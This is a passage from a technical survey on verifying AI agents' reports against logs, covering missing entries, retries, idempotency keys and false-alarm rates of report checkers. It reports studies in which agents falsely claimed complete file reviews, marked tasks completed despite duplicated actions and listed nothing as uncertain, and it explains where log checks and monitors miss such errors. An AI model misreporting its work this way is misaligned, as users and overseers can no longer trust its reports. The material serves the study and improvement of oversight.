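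Numbering can't reveal a sender that the checker doesn't know exists, so the list of senders must be reliable too. Kekatos and colleagues simulated drones that either left the swarm or lost contact while still doing their job. When the checker treated silence as departure, it wrongly gave the all-clear 24 times. Treating silence as lost contact avoided those errors but left 27 checks undecided that the checker could have settled if it had known a drone had left. Logging the drones' arrivals and departures in the same numbered record eliminated both problems. A harness can likewise log the start and end of every sub-agent, with its run identifier.

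### Never wrong, always decisive, always on time

Even with these messages, a checker may have to give a verdict while evidence is missing. Kekatos and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no checker can always meet three requirements:

- It never gives a wrong verdict.
- It never answers "unknown".
- It always answers by the deadline.

The theorem concerns violations that a monitor should detect, but the argument also applies to the claim that all three depots received a request. Like Zhao's proof that a third verdict is necessary, it compares two histories that look identical to the checker. Suppose each depot's server sends its own record. In one history, depot C received a request but the record it sent was lost, and in the other, C received no request and had no record to send.

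Kekatos and colleagues add a deadline and the possibility that the missing message is still on its way. At the deadline, the checker has records from A and B but none from C, whether or not C's message is still on its way, so "unknown" is the only answer it can give without risking an error.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the evidence must come from at least two places, because a checker on a machine that held all the evidence wouldn't depend on messages. Second, messages can be lost or delayed indefinitely. If every message arrived within a known time, silence after that time would mean that nobody had sent one. Third, there must be a deadline, although removing it helps only if the missing evidence eventually arrives.

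Kekatos and colleagues have a narrower result for a single source. If a sender transmits nothing during some period, a checker that is never wrong can't conclude that an event did not happen in that period unless another source would have recorded it. In the depot example, the sub-agent's silence therefore doesn't establish that it never sent the request. The checker can still flag the missing evidence for a reviewer, but the flag shouldn't be worded as a finding that the claim is false.

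Missing entries are the main reason to allow an "undetermined" verdict. In tests on the drone swarm with nine violations, a central verifier that couldn't report missing evidence gave three wrong all-clears, while the full protocol gave none. However, in the simulation of reporting overhead, the verifier returned "unknown" in 26 of 69 checks even with every event report and highest-number message switched on. An operator who can tolerate occasional errors may prefer an estimate of how likely the claim is to be true, especially if they have measured the log's loss rate.

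### Drawing conclusions despite known gaps

A checker can sometimes avoid returning "undetermined" for a claim that involves a gap in the log, because researchers in process mining and runtime verification have developed ways to use the remaining entries.

*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues, 2016) describes a method in which an analyst marks each activity as always, possibly or never observable. If an activity that always leaves an entry is missing, the run fails. For the others, the software looks for assumptions that would make the log fit the expected process. In the paper's example, some applicants for a residence permit in Italy obtain an identity certificate and then present it. A log that has an entry for presenting the certificate but none for obtaining it is "conditionally compliant", meaning it fits the procedure if the applicant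 obtained the certificate earlier. A log with steps from two mutually exclusive branches is non-compliant, whatever entries are missing.

The same approach could spare an agent many flags. If depot C's supplier issued an order number for 15,750 litres, somebody must have sent a request, even if its entry is missing. But the checker should infer a missing action only if the logged event was physically or technically impossible without it, not because the agent was supposed to take it. If the instructions require a test before every deployment, a deployment in the log doesn't prove that the agent ran one, and the checker can't assume the agent followed the instructions when that is what it is there to test.

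*Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for calculating with missing values. It represents an unknown value by the range it could have, and gives a firm result only if every value in that range leads to the same result. Suppose depot C's amount is missing, but no depot can order more than 20,000 litres. The other two amounts add up to 32,100, so total demand is between 32,100 and 52,100 litres. The checker can't determine whether "about 48,000 litres" is correct, but it can reject "about 60,000".

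A calculation can also recover from a gap. If the checker keeps a running total that restarts each morning, one lost entry makes the total uncertain only until the next morning. Leucker and colleagues assume that the checker can tell when a gap begins and ends. Numbered events and regular messages giving the highest number so far can help it do this.

### A signed log can still be incomplete

Signed logs, which vendors often promote as reliable audit trails, can still omit events. A signature shows who supplied the entries and that nobody has changed them since. A hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, exposes later edits if an outside party holds a copy of a recent fingerprint. Neither method can detect an event that the software left out before signing.

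The agent's log in Zhao's email case is signed and chained, and it passes verification even though it has no entry for the fourth email. Zhao also proves in general that verifying signed entries can't show that a person approved every email, because the entries would be the same if the agent had sent one unapproved email that its software didn't record.

Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and making aider falsify its own records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. Comparing the records with a log from outside the harness caught every case.

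A more capable reader doesn't solve the problem. Dai and colleagues asked two models whether each record was faithful. The first model called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest records. The second called 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones. Their answers therefore didn't distinguish the two groups.

The outside log is also incomplete. It records traffic between the harness and the model, but the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model. Dai and colleagues' outside log has only the exit code for that output, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded. An agent's claim about its final test run may therefore have weaker independent support than its claims about earlier test runs.

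### Which gaps can be closed

Operators can prevent many of these gaps, although each remedy has a cost or a limit:

| Cause | Remedy | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Keep every run that someone may need to check | More storage |
| Content capture off | Switch it on for the fields the checker uses | The log then holds sensitive text |
| Full buffers | Make the tool wait until there is room | A slower agent |
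| Truncation | Store the full output or at least its end | More storage |
| Redaction | Store a keyed fingerprint of the hidden value | Confirms exact matches only |
| Expired entries | Check the report before the log deletes them | Later disputes still lack evidence |
| Cached results | Log each use of a stored answer | Requires changes to the cache |
| Other identities | Link sub-agents to the main agent and give each agent its own account | Other companies may not pass the identifiers on |

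Once an entry is missing, the checker can recover it only if another copy exists. Kekatos and colleagues tested two rules for when drones should delete their copies of reports, in runs where a relay was destroyed. When the drones deleted each report as soon as the relay confirmed receipt, the missing evidence could not be recovered, and none of the six runs reached a final verdict. When they kept each report until the verifier confirmed receipt, all six runs reached one. Agent tools can follow the second rule by keeping their local entries until the central log or the checker has confirmed receipt.

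Some gaps will remain, because another company may refuse to share its log, privacy rules may require deletion, or a disk may fail before anyone has copied it. Numbering can show that entries are missing, but not what they contained. Zhao advises auditors to name the missing record whenever they return "undecidable", and a checker can do the same. For depot C, it might report "Undetermined: entries 3 and 4 from the sub-agent are missing."

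## Retried, duplicated and reversed actions

The checker found depot B's log entries but flagged the claim because they showed two calls instead of one. The log recorded each attempt to send the request, while the agent reported only that it had sent it.

Network logs normally record each attempt separately. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for HTTP spans* recommends one span, or log event, per attempt and advises against adding another HTTP span for the operation as a whole. A failed attempt gets the status "Error" and stays in the log even if a retry succeeds. If 2% of calls fail once and then succeed on a retry, about 70% (1 − 0.98⁵⁹) of runs with 59 calls will contain at least one error, even though every action eventually succeeded.

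### Depot B under three rules

In full, the log for depot B looks like this:

| Time | Log event | Idempotency key |
|---|---|---|
| 09:56:00 | First call, 15,900 litres | `fuel-B-1` |
| 09:56:30 | Timeout, no reply | `fuel-B-1` |
| 09:56:32 | Second call, 15,900 litres | `fuel-B-1` |
| 09:56:33 | Success, order accepted | `fuel-B-1` |

The verdict on "I sent the fuel request to depot B" depends on how the checker treats the two attempts:

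| Rule | Verdict | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any error counts as failure | Flag | Flags every successful retry |
| The last attempt counts | Supported | Ignores what earlier attempts did |
| Group attempts by key | Supported, one order | Requires a server that honours keys |

The last-attempt rule can still raise false alarms. Suppose an agent creates a folder, but the network loses the reply. The agent tries again and gets the error "folder already exists". If it then reports that it created the folder, the rule would flag this true report because the last attempt failed. The rule can also pass a false claim. If the agent had used a new key for its second call to depot B, and the server had acted on both calls, the depot would have received orders for 31,800 litres, but the rule would still accept the claim "I ordered 15,900 litres".

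Grouping by key gives a range for the number of orders. Let *S* be the number of keys with at least one successful attempt, and *U* the number of keys whose attempts all ended without a clear answer. If the server carries out each key at most once, then:

*S* ≤ number of orders ≤ *S* + *U*

Depot B has *S* = 1 and *U* = 0, so there is exactly one order. If the retry had used a new key, *S* and *U* would both be 1, and there could be one order or two. The log would still support "I ordered the fuel", but it would not show whether "I placed one order" was true.

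### Retries that the agent can't see

The agent made both calls to depot B itself, so it could have mentioned the retry. Other retries happen in software between the agent and the service. According to *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, the company's client libraries can retry requests automatically, with growing pauses between attempts. The retry behavior depends on the library, its version and how the developer set it up. An agent might call a payment tool once and receive one answer while the HTTP log records three requests. The report "I called the payment tool once" would then match the harness's log but seem to conflict with the HTTP log.

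These retries can also cause real duplicates. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested agents on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and deliberately made some calls fail. A ledger recorded every action the services carried out, including duplicates the agents never noticed. When a client library silently retried failed calls up to three times, the share of runs with these failures in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. If a service had acted but its reply was missing, the library repeated the action before the agent received any sign of a problem.

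Message queues can create duplicates too. Many are designed to deliver each message *at least once*, so they resend it until the recipient confirms it. If the confirmation gets lost, the queue sends the message again, and the recipient may act on it twice. The agent sees only a normal success. In Li's tests, the six strongest models produced duplicates in 74% of runs with a repeated delivery, and two weaker models did so in 75%. Using a better model made almost no difference because no error prompted the agent to check.

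An order request can be delivered twice and produce only one order, because a well-designed recipient ignores the repeat. The delivery log is therefore not a reliable count of orders.

### What a timeout leaves open

A timeout shows only that no reply arrived in time. The depot's server may never have acted on the request, or it may have acted but its reply was lost. The request may also still be on its way and take effect later. The caller's log is the same in all three cases. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response channel, which carries the answer to the agent, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the world, and either can fail without the other.

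A request that returns an explicit error may still have taken effect. Stripe therefore tells developers to treat the result of a request that returned code 500, a general server error, as indeterminate.

The two generals' problem, a thought experiment, shows the limits of adding confirmations. Two generals camped on separate hills will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack unless he knows the message arrived, so General B sends an acknowledgement. B won't attack unless he knows the acknowledgement arrived, so A must acknowledge it, and so on.

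Halpern and Moses prove by induction in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that no number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. If no messages are delivered, B doesn't know about the plan. They then assume that *k* delivered messages can't guarantee a joint attack but *k* + 1 can. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other must attack even if the message didn't arrive. So *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

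The fuel agent's problem is easier because the agent doesn't have to act at the same moment as the depot. It needs only one reply confirming the order. But the sender of the last message can't tell from its own records whether that message arrived. After a timeout, the agent is that sender, so its log alone can't show whether the depot received the request.

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why an application needs the program at the other end to report whether it acted on a message. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message to the destination computer. This was of little use to applications, because the computer could still fail before acting on the message.

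The end-to-end argument holds that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the applications at both ends of a connection. Suppressing duplicates is one such function. A network can discard a duplicate that it created by mistake, but it treats an application's retry as a new message. Only the application can recognise that both messages contain the same request.

### How an idempotency key works

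An idempotency key lets the receiving application recognise the repeat. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the procedure:

1. The client generates a unique key for the operation and sends it with the request.
2. The server carries out the request and saves the reply under that key, whether the request succeeded or failed.
3. If another request arrives with the same key, the server returns the saved reply without acting again.
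4. If the second request has different parameters, the server rejects it.

Stripe also marks a saved reply with the header `Idempotent-Replayed: true`. If depot B's server did this, a marked reply to the second call would mean that the first call had placed the order, and an unmarked reply would mean that the second had. There would be one order in either case.

A saved reply can also mislead a checker. Because Stripe saves 500 errors too, every retry under the same key returns the same error. After an incident, Stripe tries to repair failed operations and notifies the customer's software of any objects it creates, but the saved error doesn't change. An agent could learn of a payment from such a notification and report it truthfully, even though every attempt in its log returned an error.

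Keys prevented most duplicates in Li's tests. At first, only the billing service and one social platform accepted keys. In a second version, every action that wasn't already safe to repeat accepted one. Agents then attached a key in 98% of runs with faults, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

The remaining duplicates came from inconsistent use of keys. Retries with the original key never duplicated the action, but 68% of retries after a first attempt without a key did. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the action happened twice. A checker that groups attempts by key would separate these attempts, so it should also look for calls with the same recipient and amount under similar keys.

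Expired keys cause the opposite error. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours in the first version of its API and for 30 days in the second. Reusing a key after the server has deleted it can start a new operation. If an agent using the first version sends a payment on Monday and reuses the key on Thursday, the customer may pay twice, but a checker that groups only by key will count one payment. The checker must also account for how long the service keeps its keys.

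Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate each key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time period. If the software recalculates the key at each attempt, a retry just after the period ends will get a new one. If the user wants two identical orders and the agent places them close together, both could get the same key, and the server would then drop the second.

### Attempt numbers and linked events

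For services that don't accept keys, the client can at least record which attempts belong together. OpenTelemetry's `http.request.resend_count` field numbers each repeat of a request. The number also rises when a server redirects the client to another address or requires it to log in, so a 1 doesn't always mean that the first attempt failed. The field covers only repeats within one call to a client library, so the numbering starts again when an agent makes a second tool call, as happened with depot B.

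A parent event can cover the agent's retries as well. Yandex Cloud's *Retries* describes a scheme in which a parent span represents the whole operation and each attempt is a child span with the status `ERROR` or `OK`. A checker should compare "I sent the request" with the parent span and "the call worked first time" with the child spans. Since OpenTelemetry discourages an extra HTTP span around the attempts, the harness would usually have to create the parent, and it would need to recognise that two tool calls had the same purpose.

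Neither method resolves an ambiguous timeout. Both organise what the caller recorded, and the caller never found out what happened.

### Asking the receiving system

A state check can settle this by querying the depot's system for the order. Saltzer and colleagues recommend the same approach for copying files. The receiving program reads the new file back from its disk, calculates a checksum (a short number that changes if the contents change) and sends it back for comparison with the original's checksum. They describe programmers at MIT who relied instead on checksums between each pair of network gateways. A faulty gateway swapped bytes while copying data internally, where the checksums didn't cover it, and corrupted some of an operating system's source files.

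The check has to cover every detail of the claim. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues give the example of an invoice row that exists but lacks required fields because the system completed only part of the work. Their software therefore compares the invoice number and amount, and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". For depot B, a checker would look for an order of 15,900 litres from this agent on this date.

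Querying the server before retrying works well when the server has already acted and only the reply is missing. The six strongest models in Li's tests usually did this, and they duplicated the action in only 0.5% of such runs. When the first request was still on its way, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because the query found nothing and they sent the request again.

Li proves that this error is unavoidable for a service without keys unless the delay has a known limit. Suppose two histories both begin with a timeout, but the first request never takes effect in one and takes effect after a delay *δ* in the other. An agent that always completes the task in the first history must resend the request within some time *T*. If *δ* is longer than *T* plus the time *λ* that a new record takes to become visible, every query before the retry gives the same answer in both histories.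 The agent therefore retries in the second history too, and the action happens twice.

The proof concerns agents, but the same uncertainty applies to a checker that queries the depot at 10:00, because an order missing from the result may still appear at 10:05. If the service guarantees that requests take effect within *Δ* or not at all, the checker can wait until *Δ* + *λ* after the request before querying, and then rely on the result.

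Waiting before the query is practical when the delay has a short upper limit. In Li's runs with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, agents whose software waited two minutes before the query acted exactly once 99% of the time. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, agents with a one-hour wait did so in only 84% of runs.

Other people can change the state before the check. If a colleague cancels depot B's order at 09:59, a query at 10:00 may find nothing, although the agent did place the order. Or the agent's request may have failed while a colleague ordered the same amount by phone, and the checker would credit the agent with the colleague's order. Stripe recommends storing the customer's own identifier in each new record, which would prevent this mistake. Detecting the cancellation requires a history of changes, because a query for current orders can't show a cancelled one.

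Some services offer no query. The strongest models in Li's tests duplicated fewer actions on these services (13%) than on services whose query returned up-to-date results (28%). The models usually asked a human operator when they couldn't check, but when they could, they trusted an answer that didn't include pending requests. For the same reason, a checker should return "undetermined" while a request may still be pending.

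### One call, forty records

A batch call leaves fewer events in the log than the agent reports, the reverse of the usual mismatch. An agent may truthfully report "I updated 40 customer records" when the log has only one call. The checker should get the number of changed records from the tool's reply, not from the number of log events. However, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues warn that a service may return a success code after making only some of the changes.

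Suppose an agent tries to add forty rows to a table, but the call times out after the service has added twenty. A careful agent checks the table and sends only the missing twenty. The log then contains a failed call with forty rows and a successful call with twenty. All forty rows are in the table, so the agent's claim that it added them is true, but a checker that looks for a successful call with forty rows will flag it.

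A less careful agent resends all forty rows and leaves sixty in the table. Its log ends with a successful call for forty rows, so the last-attempt rule accepts the claim "I added 40 rows". In a test with four models, Li found duplicates in 25% of runs with an interrupted batch, but none when the service accepted a key and could resume the batch where it had stopped.

### Actions that the agent later undid

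An agent may also reverse an action, for example by refunding a payment. Li keeps two counts for each required action: *x*, the number of times it happened, including any that the agent later undid, and *ℓ*, the number still in effect at the end. If an agent charges a customer twice by mistake and refunds one charge, *x* = 2 and *ℓ* = 1. The agent can truthfully report that the customer has paid for one order, but not that it charged the customer once. Li counts the second charge as a duplicate despite the refund, because the charge still happened.

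Checking a report against the wrong record causes false alarms. If an agent reports "I booked the room and then cancelled it", a state check finds no booking and seems to contradict the first half, although the log contains both actions. If the agent reports "no test accounts remain" after creating and deleting three, a count of creations in the log seems to contradict the claim, but the current state supports it. As a rough rule, the log is the right record for claims about what the agent did, and the current state is the right one for claims about how things are now.

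Some actions have no full reversal. An agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient still has both messages.

### Claims that a retry makes false

Ignoring every retry would hide real errors. Whether one matters depends on what the claim counts:

| Claim about depot B | What to count | Same key, one order | Different keys, two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I ordered the fuel" | At least one order | True | True |
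| "I placed one order" | Orders | True | False |
| "I called the depot's server once" | Calls | False | False |
| "The call worked first time" | Attempts up to the first success | False | False |

The last claim is false even if the first request reached the depot, because the call returned no answer and the agent had to repeat it. "I emailed the customer once" is false if two emails arrived, even if a client library or queue sent the second without the agent's knowledge. In that case the flag is correct, although the agent was not dishonest.

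Agents seldom mention the duplicates they cause. In 1,279 runs with at least one duplicate, Li found that the agent marked the task as completed 90% of the time. In 80% of the runs, it also listed no action as uncertain. These runs contained deliberate faults, so the figures don't show how often duplicates occur in ordinary use. The instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once, so "completed" was wrong. Because "completed" gives no number to compare with the log, a checker can catch this error only if it takes the required number from the user's instructions.

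## How often flags are false alarms

All four flags in the depot example were false alarms. When some claims are true and others false, the share of flags that are correct depends on three rates:

- the base rate *b*, the share of claims that are false;
- the detection rate *d*, the share of false claims that the checker flags;
- the false-alarm rate *f*, the share of true claims that the checker flags.

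Flagged false claims make up *bd* of all claims, and flagged true claims make up (1 − *b*)*f*. The share of flags that are correct, or precision, is therefore:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose a checker flags 90% of false claims and 5% of true ones, and 5% of claims are false. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags on average 45 of the 50 false ones and 47.5 of the 950 true ones, so 48.6% of its flags are correct. If 1% of claims are false, it raises 9 correct flags and 49.5 false alarms, so 15.4% of its flags are correct.

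| Share of claims that are false | Precision | Precision if the checker caught every false claim | Precision if it flagged 2.5% of true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81.8% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 48.6% | 51.3% | 65.5% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 16.8% | 26.7% |

Catching every false claim barely raises precision, while halving the false-alarm rate raises it considerably.

The formula implies that training agents to report more accurately makes a larger share of flags false alarms if the checker stays the same. If training reduces false claims from 5% to 1%, the share of flags that are correct falls from about half to less than one in six. To keep nine flags in ten correct, the checker would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% when 5% of claims are false and 0.1% when 1% are.

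A pass is more informative than a flag. When 5% of claims are false, only about 1 in 180 of the claims this checker passes is false.

### Rare intrusions and ignored alarms

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this reasoning to computer security. Axelsson's example is a small network that, in one day, produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 belong to an intrusion. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real.

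Axelsson cited studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggesting that most operators lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms are false. Axelsson knew of no similar experiments in computer security, but expected that security staff would learn to ignore all alarms if only a small share were real.

False claims by agents are far more common than the intrusions in Axelsson's example, so a report checker can be useful at a much higher false-alarm rate than an intrusion detector can.

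### Several claims in one report

A user usually receives a whole report, and each claim in it gives the checker another chance to raise a false alarm. For a report with *n* true claims, if the checker's errors are independent:

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With a 5% false-alarm rate on each claim, the checker flags 18.5% of truthful reports with four claims, 40.1% of those with ten and 64.2% of those with twenty. An operator who rejects every flagged report therefore penalises agents for giving more detail. Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem in training, where rewarding only the avoidance of false claims encourages omissions.

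The errors are seldom independent, because many claims depend on the same log. Suppose an outage affects 4% of reports and causes the checker to flag every claim in them. In the other reports it flags about 1% of true claims, so its overall false-alarm rate is still 5%. The chance that a truthful report with ten claims receives at least one flag is now:

0.04 + 0.96 × (1 − 0.9896¹⁰) = 13.5%

The checker raises as many false alarms as before, but they fall on a third as many reports. Some of those reports have ten flags, all caused by a single outage, which a reviewer could easily mistake for ten separate pieces of evidence.

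### FaithDetector's 42 false alarms

Yang and colleagues tested FaithDetector on reports from ordinary coding sessions. They had found unfaithful claims in 162 of 435 reports (37.24%). Of those 162, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

The researchers ran FaithDetector and a simpler baseline on 419 of the 435 reports. Both used GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, and had access to each report and the records from before it. The baseline received only the question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" FaithDetector also received guidance based on the kinds of misreporting they had found earlier.

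The main measure was macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for unfaithful claims and one for faithful claims. FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the baseline 80.42%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9.7 to 15.5 points for the difference. The scoring covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. Working back from the published percentages gives these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
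| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| False-alarm rate | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Precision | 90.9% | 78.7% |

Other checkers have done much worse. Gurram's rule against unfamiliar numbers had a precision of 0.24, meaning about three in four of its flags were false alarms. Kaynar and colleagues' early monitor issued 118 vetoes, 39 of which rejected correct answers. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's hand check, the human coder overruled 7 of the 33 rejections.

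FaithDetector's precision depends heavily on the base rate of unfaithful claims, which was 20.5% among the scored claims. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision would fall to 67% if 5% of claims were unfaithful, and to 28% if 1% were.

Yang and colleagues describe the cause of only one of the 42 false alarms, the `npm install` claim that FaithDetector rejected because there was no later check that the file existed. The same strictness can be useful. In another report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector detected the difference, while the baseline found nothing clearly wrong.

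The 2.2% false-alarm rate leaves out some of the hardest claims, because the researchers excluded any they could not settle from the records. In their separate set of disputed claims, they left 56 of 395 unresolved for this reason. If the same share of claims in ordinary reports were unresolvable, there would be about 390 of them in addition to the 2,356 that were scored. A two-verdict checker that flagged all 390 would add almost as many unconfirmable flags as FaithDetector had correct ones.

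The labels may contain errors too. One researcher annotated the reports and another checked the annotations, but the paper acknowledges that the labels may share the detector's mistakes.

Unfaithful claims also tend to occur in the same reports. The scored reports averaged 5.8 claims each. If one claim in five were unfaithful at random, about 73% of reports would contain at least one, but only 37% of the annotated reports did. Flags on a report therefore deserve more attention once a reviewer has confirmed one unfaithful claim in it than flags on a report with no confirmed problem.

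### How base rates vary

Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models on five file-review tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. In 35.9% of the runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review without opening every file. The rate ranged from 8% for Grok-4.6 to 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the tasks and so contributed only 40 runs.

Suppose a checker gives each run one verdict on whether the report falsely claims that the agent read every file. If it catches 90% of the reports that make this claim and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, 96% of its flags would be correct for Gemini but only 61% for Grok, which made the claim less often. Many of Grok's other reports still weren't candid. In 54 of its 100 runs, the report didn't mention the unopened files but didn't claim that Grok had read them all either, so a checker of claims would have nothing false to flag.

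The base rate also depends on the instructions. In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues told agents to delegate part of the reading to sub-agents or to do it all themselves. Requiring sub-agents reduced explicit false claims of a complete review from 34.5% of runs to 16.3%. With the same checker, precision would fall from 90% to 78% because fewer reports would be false.

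These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday work. The researchers designed large, interconnected sets of files partly because agents did not reliably make false claims when working with simpler ones.

Base rates also differ by kind of claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions contained about twice as many action claims as outcome claims. Yet of the 339 problem claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 235 overstated success and only 13 misstated whether or when an action had occurred or what it had changed. Those 339 were claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were a problem, and users may notice a failed result more readily than a misdescribed action. Even so, a flag on an action claim such as "I ran the tests" seems more likely to be a false alarm than a flag on an outcome claim such as "the bug is fixed".

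Suppose 3% of action claims and 30% of outcome claims were false. At FaithDetector's detection and false-alarm rates, 55% of flags on action claims would be correct, compared with 94% of flags on outcome claims. An operator should make separate estimates for the two kinds of claim.

### When the log shows a mistake that the report avoids

A checker can correctly describe an agent's mistake and still be wrong about the agent's report. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 97 tasks modelled on industrial quality control. Each task is a series of statistical analyses, some of which are valid only if an earlier test succeeds. For example, a capability index measures how well a process stays within its specified limits, but it means little if the process is unstable. An agent that finds instability should stop or change course.

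Agents submitted a structured trace of their analyses along with a written report. Software scored the trace and counted any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the report didn't use the result. Quality-control experts separately judged whether the report relied on invalid evidence, without knowing which model had written it.

The software and the experts scored the same 40 decisions in which the agent should have stopped or changed course. With the sample weighted to represent the full benchmark, the software scored 17% of these decisions as correct and the experts 50%. The software marked 32 of the 40 as errors, but in 15 of those the report either left out the invalid result or used an alternative that the experts accepted. If an operator flagged the report for each of these errors, 15 of the 32 flags would be false alarms.

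The software checked whether each agent had avoided a forbidden calculation, and these 15 had not. If an agent calculates the index, then realises that the process is unstable and tells the user to disregard the figure, its report is sound even though it broke the rule.

Reports can also contain errors that the trace doesn't show. Of 20 decisions in which continuing was correct, the software judged 90% to be correct and the experts judged 75% to be correct.

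Peng and colleagues tried three language models as substitutes for the experts. The models' judgments agreed only moderately with the experts', and the three models gave different estimates of how often the reports relied on invalid evidence.

### An audit of simple detectors

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) studies rules that turn an agent's log into labels such as "verified". Agents solved arithmetic word problems with a calculator that had a 15% chance of returning a wrong result on each call. One rule counted an agent as having checked its work if it sent the calculator the same expression in two separate steps.

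One of the researchers reviewed 81 logs for which this label could be compared, and agreed with the rule on 67 of them. Most of that agreement came from 63 logs that both the reviewer and the rule labeled as having no check. The reviewer found a genuine check in only 6 logs. The rule labeled 16 logs as having a check, and only 4 of those labels were correct. Cohen's kappa was 0.29.

All 12 wrong credits occurred because the rule treated any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. In the two cases the rule missed, the agent said a result was wrong and explained why, but did not recalculate it. If those agents had reported "I checked the result", a checker based on this rule would have flagged two true claims.

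Because the reviewer had chosen the logs by hand and could see the automatic labels, two other annotators labelled 40 randomly chosen logs without seeing those labels. They agreed no better with each other on whether the agent had verified its work, with a kappa of 0.29. The measured false-alarm rate for a claim like "I verified the total" will therefore depend on whose judgement counts as correct.

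The audit also shows that a true claim can contradict a log that is complete and was written on time. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the agent continued with 6 without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. A checker that treats tool outputs as correct would flag the claim "the result is 6". Claude Opus 4.8 replaced the wrong value in 417 of the 460 cases in which the software could determine what had happened, and in 260 of them it neither repeated the calculation nor mentioned the error.

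The opposite happened in a chemistry task where agents looked up molecular energies they could not work out themselves. They used a wrong value in 681 of 702 cases. A report based on such a value would be false but would still match the log and pass the check. A checker needs a source other than the faulty tool to get either case right.

Some faults affected hundreds of runs at once. In the chemistry task, the server running gpt-oss-20b returned tool calls as plain text in 359 runs because its software could not parse several lookups requested together. In the runs without planted errors, the model answered 52% of questions correctly when the affected runs were included and 97% when they were excluded. This fault caused errors in scoring answers, but a checker that reads the same damaged records would produce false alarms in similar clusters.

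Better rules helped with some problems. A revised rule for tracing what happened to each wrong value could detect the correct value inside a longer calculation or in the agent's text. For one model, undecided cases fell from 56 of 155 to 6, without rerunning any agent.

Consistency alone is weak evidence that a checker is right. Smyth and colleagues had a language model judge 774 incomplete reviews eight times each, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. This rules out much random variation, but a model that misreads a claim the same way each time will repeat the false alarm.

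### Benign triggers

Security analysts call an alarm a *benign trigger* when it correctly detects suspicious-looking activity that has a harmless explanation, such as a scheduled scan of the company's own network. The term is useful because false-alarm counts often combine these alarms with detector malfunctions.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is a study of how analysts view the alarms from their security tools. The 99% in the title comes from one participant's estimate. Security vendor Vectra AI writes in its guide *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack* that, according to the paper, the 99% consists mostly of benign triggers and does not necessarily measure how well the technology performs.

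The flag for depot B is very similar. The checker read the two calls correctly but had no information that a retry with the same key is harmless. By contrast, Gurram's monitor malfunctioned when it treated list numbering as figures.

Both flags are false alarms if the claim is true, but they need different remedies. A programmer can correct the code that extracts numbers. For flags that involve a timeout, the better remedy is to include the retry's key and the number of orders, so that a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in seconds. Suppressing all of these flags would be a mistake, since some timeouts lead to a second order.

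Alahmadi and colleagues list five properties that help analysts validate alarms quickly: reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable. By that standard, a flag that reads "no entry for depot A as of 10:00; this log can be six minutes late" is better than one that reads "no match".

An operator can have reviewers choose one of three reasons when they close a flag: the report was wrong, the checker misread the log, or the checker read the log correctly but the difference from the report was harmless. Many misread logs would suggest faulty code in the checker, and many harmless differences would suggest that the checker needs more context.

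### Dividing false alarms by cause

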